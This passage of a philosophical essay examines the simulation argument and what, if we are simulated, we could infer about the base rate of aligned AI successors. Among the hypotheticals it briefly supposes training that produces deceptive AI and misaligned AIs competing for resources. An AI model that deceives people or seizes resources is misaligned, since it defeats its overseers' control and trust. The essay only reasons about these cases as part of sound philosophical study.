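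The argument therefore seems to undermine itself. Its premises are facts about computers and AI, but its conclusion, that we may well be simulated, gives us a reason to doubt those facts.

### Doubting your hands but not your physics

The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, sets out the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

1. *Good evidence.* Science supports claims about the physical limits of computation.
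2. *Impoverished evidence.* Nothing we have observed supports any claim that bears on whether we are simulated, such as the claim that we have real, unsimulated hands.
3. *Parity of evidence.* We know at least as much about what our own bodies are made of as about the limits of computation.

Bostrom's argument needs the first claim to estimate computing power. It needs the second because good evidence that we have real hands would override his principle of indifference. But if the third claim is true, people who lack that evidence can hardly know what a planet-sized computer could do. Birch calls it "selective scepticism" to accept the first two claims and reject the third, and he sees no good reason to do so.

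Chalmers (2022), in *Online Appendices for Reality+*, gives an example in which it seems reasonable to trust a statistic over your eyes. Suppose you know that nine out of ten zebras in zoos are holograms, and you look at one that happens to be real. You should still be 90% confident that it is a hologram, because what you know about zoos outweighs what you see. In the same way, knowing that most people like you are simulated would outweigh the sight of your hands. But someone who has been behind the scenes at the zoo can tell you about the holograms, whereas nobody has seen our world from outside, so our evidence that simulations are easy to run comes from the world we are supposed to doubt.

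Birch argues that the computers in our world don't set even a lower limit on the power of computers outside the simulation. A real machine must be at least as powerful as any machine it simulates, but simulators don't have to simulate a powerful computer to convince us that one is possible. They could just simulate the experiences of a single person who believes such a computer is possible. Birch thinks a simulated person could confidently infer only that at least one mature civilisation can run at least one simulation.

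The objection applies equally to AI. If simulators can mislead us about how much a computer can do, they can also mislead us about how AI systems turn out when people train them.

### What Bostrom's reply protects

Bostrom answers the objection in his FAQ by considering two cases. If we are simulated, the world outside contains at least one simulation, and his third alternative is true. If we are not simulated, our evidence about computing power is not misleading, and the original argument works. Either way, at least one of the three alternatives is true.

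This works if the third alternative is only that *we* are simulated. If it is that almost everyone like us is simulated, Birch has a counterexample. Our simulators might need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate one person, so we could be simulated even though hardly anyone else is. "We are simulated" would then have to be a fourth alternative.

Birch also doubts that the repaired argument tells us how confident to be. He changes the DNA example so that only people without the sequence reliably hear the true share of carriers. If you hear that it is 60%, whether you should be at least 60% confident that you are a carrier depends on what carriers usually hear. Suppose the true share is 60% and each carrier hears one of ten figures at random, including the true one. Out of a hundred people, all forty non-carriers hear "60%", but only about six of the sixty carriers do, so someone who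 hears it has only a 13% chance of being a carrier. Similarly, if most simulated people saw evidence that simulations were impossible, our seeing evidence that they were possible would suggest that we were not simulated.

Even if Bostrom's reply succeeds completely, we can learn almost nothing from it about q, the alignment base rate. If we are simulated, we can infer only that the outside world contains at least one simulation. Suppose base reality contains a hundred successors, and that each aligned one has a 10% chance of running a transition simulation while each misaligned one has a 1% chance. The chance that at least one such simulation exists is over 99.9% if q is 0.9, and about 86% if q is 0.1. Its existence therefore favours the higher value by less than 1.2 to one. With a thousand successors, at least one simulation would be almost certain on either value, so we would learn almost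 nothing about q from its existence.

The earlier calculations used r_A and r_M, the rates at which each kind of successor runs simulations, to infer more from the premise that we are simulated. But we estimated those rates from what people and AIs in our own world might want. If we are not simulated, all that evidence is sound, but there is no simulator to identify.

### Two ways to run the argument

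Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, distinguishes two versions of the simulation argument, which differ in how much they assume about the world outside.

The first version, which he calls Type 1, is roughly Bostrom's original argument. It starts from our standard scientific picture and takes the estimates of future computing power as very probably true.

This commits us to a surprisingly firm view of base reality. If you are 99% confident in the estimates and, given that they are right, think you have a one-third chance of being simulated, then you give a 33% probability to being simulated with the estimates right about the world outside. If your remaining 1% goes entirely to being simulated with the estimates wrong, your total probability of being simulated is 34%. Conditional on being simulated, you are therefore 97% sure how much computing power is available in a world you have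 never observed. Carlsmith finds it intuitively plausible that simulated people should be much less sure than that.

A Type 1 argument assumes, without giving evidence, that base reality has our physics and our sort of computers. If so, it is natural to suppose that base reality has our sort of AI too, and whatever we learn about alignment here would apply there. We could then say quite a lot about q.

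Carlsmith prefers the second version, Type 2, which doesn't depend on any estimate of computing power. It concerns how to divide your credence among similar worlds that all contain someone with your observations. He imagines a scientist in a white room, about to press a button that will create a billion simulated people with exactly the experiences she is having now. The simulated people also see a button, but theirs does nothing. He would be uncomfortable in that room believing he was the original. He also doesn't think it should matter if the machine makes a tiny mistake, so that the simulated people see different random specks of light.

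He then applies the same reasoning to whole histories. Suppose future historians run a billion simulations of our century but can't reproduce the books on your shelf. Seeing those books doesn't prove you are unsimulated, because before you looked, you had no more reason to expect them on the one unsimulated planet than on any particular simulated one. For each possible world in which the books are on the unsimulated planet, there are a billion similar ones in which they are on a simulated planet. So you can't believe both that simulated people vastly outnumber unsimulated ones and that you are probably unsimulated.

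The reasoning may extend much further. Suppose the government announces that it will never simulate humans, but will run a billion simulations of civilisations of squid people, who will wrongly expect to simulate some third animal. You have hands and no tentacles, so you aren't one of the squid people. Carlsmith's best guess is that you still shouldn't believe the whole announcement. Before you had any evidence, it was just as likely that some other animal would simulate a billion planets of humans, who would wrongly expect to simulate squid people.

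If that is right, our simulators may have nothing in common with us. We could study human AI companies for years and learn about the simulators' own transition only to the extent that different species build AI in similar ways. We can't learn from a Type 2 argument how similar those ways are, so we need our own view of q and of how closely simulated worlds resemble real ones.

Carlsmith doesn't know what credences we should end up with, but one of his examples illustrates the effect on q. In it, we have 64% credence that we are unsimulated and 36% that we are simulated. The 36% includes 16 points where our computing estimates are right about the world outside and 20 where they are wrong. Suppose our evidence about AI suggests that q is 0.7, and we would guess 0.5 without any evidence. If our evidence about AI is sound outside exactly when the computing estimates are, our estimate of q should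 be 0.7 if we are unsimulated but only about 0.59 if we are simulated.

### Expected numbers

Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, avoids much of the objection by using our evidence only on the assumption that we are not simulated, in which case the evidence does describe base reality. Thomas then asks how many simulated people we should expect for each unsimulated one, counting only people who live on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth.

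In one example, if you are unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that nobody ever simulates people like you and a 10% chance that there are a hundred simulated people for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is therefore ten. Being unsimulated in a world without simulations gets a weight of 9, and being unsimulated in a world with them gets a weight of 1. In the world with simulations, you are a hundred times as likely to be simulated as unsimulated, so being simulated gets a weight of 100. The odds that you are simulated are then 100 to 10, or ten to one, even though you started out thinking that simulations would probably never exist.

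Carlsmith accepts the mathematics but not necessarily the 10%. Most people would arrive at such a figure by assuming that they are not simulated. Once they accept that they would almost certainly be simulated if the world were full of simulations, they could lower the 10% to almost nothing instead of concluding that they are almost certainly simulated.

The ten-to-one figure is also only a lower bound. Thomas's proof counts worlds in which at least one unsimulated person lives on something like our Earth, so base reality in those worlds contains at least one civilisation that has got about as far as ours. It leaves out worlds in which everyone who seems to live here is simulated, where there may never have been a real Earth. If the omitted worlds deserved a weight of 900, they would make up 90% of your credence in being simulated. The proof puts no upper limit on that weight, and Thomas says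 it is unclear why base reality should resemble our world. The argument may therefore give us a better reason to think that we are simulated without giving us any more information about q.

Running simulations ourselves could be evidence that we are not simulated. Thomas shows this with an arrangement in which one unsimulated world runs a hundred simulated worlds, each of those runs a hundred more, and the last ones run none. Only 101 of these 10,101 worlds contain simulations. If we found that ours was one of the 101, the chance that it was base reality would rise from about one in ten thousand to one in 101. The rest of our evidence would then also be slightly more likely to be about base reality.

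### Ancestors, strangers and inventions

How much our evidence about AI tells us about base reality depends on what the simulators were trying to copy.

The simulators might be descended from a civilisation like ours and be replaying its history. They would get many details wrong, such as the books on your shelf, but careful historians would try to reproduce the important events. Our AI research would then be a fairly good record of research done in base reality, with similar successes and failures. That would be direct evidence about AI, but only from a single transition, and we have not yet seen how it ends. We would know that the original transition left a successor, because something is running the replay, but not whether that successor was aligned.

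The simulators might instead be modelling other civilisations accurately, for instance to predict what sort of AI those civilisations will build. Their predictions would be useless if they got wrong how training shapes an AI's goals, which is also what we need to know, so they have a strong reason to simulate it accurately. Our evidence would then bear on many real transitions, although the sample may be skewed because simulators may run uncertain cases more often than clear ones. If we find that a certain training method tends to produce deceptive AI, that is probably true of similar AI in base reality however the simulators chose their sample, whereas recklessness among our companies may only reflect which civilisations they wanted to study. We could infer little from either finding about the simulators' own transition, which might have involved a very different species and a different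 kind of AI.

The simulators might instead have invented our world. Chalmers points out that people with experiences like ours needn't be in ancestor simulations, and Birch imagines simulators who enjoy giving people far more permissive laws of physics than their own. Someone designing a game could make alignment much harder than it really is, to create suspense, or much easier, so that players could win. Our experiments would then reveal the designer's choices. They might still tell us a little about base reality, since the designer might borrow heavily from the world they know, as human novelists do. But a designer could draw on base reality for human behavior, such as jealousy and office politics, and still make up how AI works.

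Suppose you begin with equal credence in q = 0.1 and q = 0.9, and experiments then show that AI systems usually end up with goals that nobody intended. If our world copies base reality in this respect, that result had an 80% chance when q is 0.1 and a 20% chance when q is 0.9. If someone invented our world, the result had a 50% chance either way. Your credence in q = 0.1 should then rise to 80% if you are certain that our world is a copy, to 65% if you think there is an even chance that it is, and to 53% if you think the chance is one in ten.

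We can't easily say which of these chances is reasonable. Replays and accurate models would be common if simulators mostly wanted to do research, and inventions would be common if they mostly wanted to be amused. But Schwarz's doubt about whether we can know what simulators want applies here too. Our only clues about their motives come from our own world, so we would be using evidence from inside the simulation to decide how far to trust that same evidence.

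There may also be several layers of simulation between us and base reality. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* argues that if simulated civilisations can run their own simulations, we have no reason to think we are near the bottom of the chain. If each layer had an 80% chance of accurately copying the one below it, our world would have an 80% chance of being an accurate copy of base reality after one layer, but only about a 33% chance after five.

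Some of our beliefs about AI depend less on observation than others do. Instrumental convergence, for example, should hold wherever resources are limited, whatever the laws of physics are. So we can expect any misaligned AIs in base reality to compete for resources too. But we can't use this kind of reasoning to work out how often people who try to build an aligned AI succeed, because that depends on how they build it, how hard they try, and how much time they have.

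### If base reality is infinite

The argument so far assumes that base reality contains a finite number of successors. If base reality is infinite, it may contain infinitely many aligned successors and infinitely many misaligned ones, in which case q is undefined. You could sort them into groups of two aligned and one misaligned, which suggests that q is two thirds. But you could also sort the same successors into groups of one aligned and two misaligned without running out of either kind, which suggests that q is one third. The share of people who are simulated is undefined for the same reason.

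Bostrom deliberately left infinite worlds out of his original paper. In the FAQ he proposes using densities. Pick a point in space and time, draw a sphere around it, and work out what fraction of the observations inside are of the kind you care about. Then let the sphere grow without limit. If the fraction settles down to some value, that value is how typical such observations are. For people who may be simulated, he would centre the sphere on the computer in base reality that ultimately runs their simulation, and let it grow there. (He describes it as a hypersphere, because it extends through time as well as space.)

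He argues that we need a measure like this anyway. In a big enough universe, every possible human observation occurs somewhere, including the misleading ones. Unless some observations are more typical than others, no experiment could count against a theory.

The same method could define q as the share of successors inside the growing sphere that are aligned. If successors are spread fairly evenly through space, this share settles to the same value wherever the sphere is centred. If they are spread unevenly, it may never settle. Suppose the first sphere contains one aligned successor, the next layer adds nine misaligned ones, the next adds ninety aligned ones, the next adds nine hundred misaligned ones, and so on. The aligned share then keeps swinging between about 9% and 91%. Galaxies outside a simulation are presumably not arranged like this, but if we are simulated, we haven't observed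 them.

Carlsmith thinks the density proposal has significant problems, and Thomas assumes that the reference class is finite. That assumption is hard to make under SIA, which favours worlds with more people in our situation. Carlsmith thinks SIA therefore plausibly makes us certain that the universe is infinite, and he doesn't know how to use it to decide *which* infinite universe we are in. If he is right, the SIA figures in the last section, such as the 83% credence that q is 0.9, depend on finding an acceptable way to compare infinite worlds.
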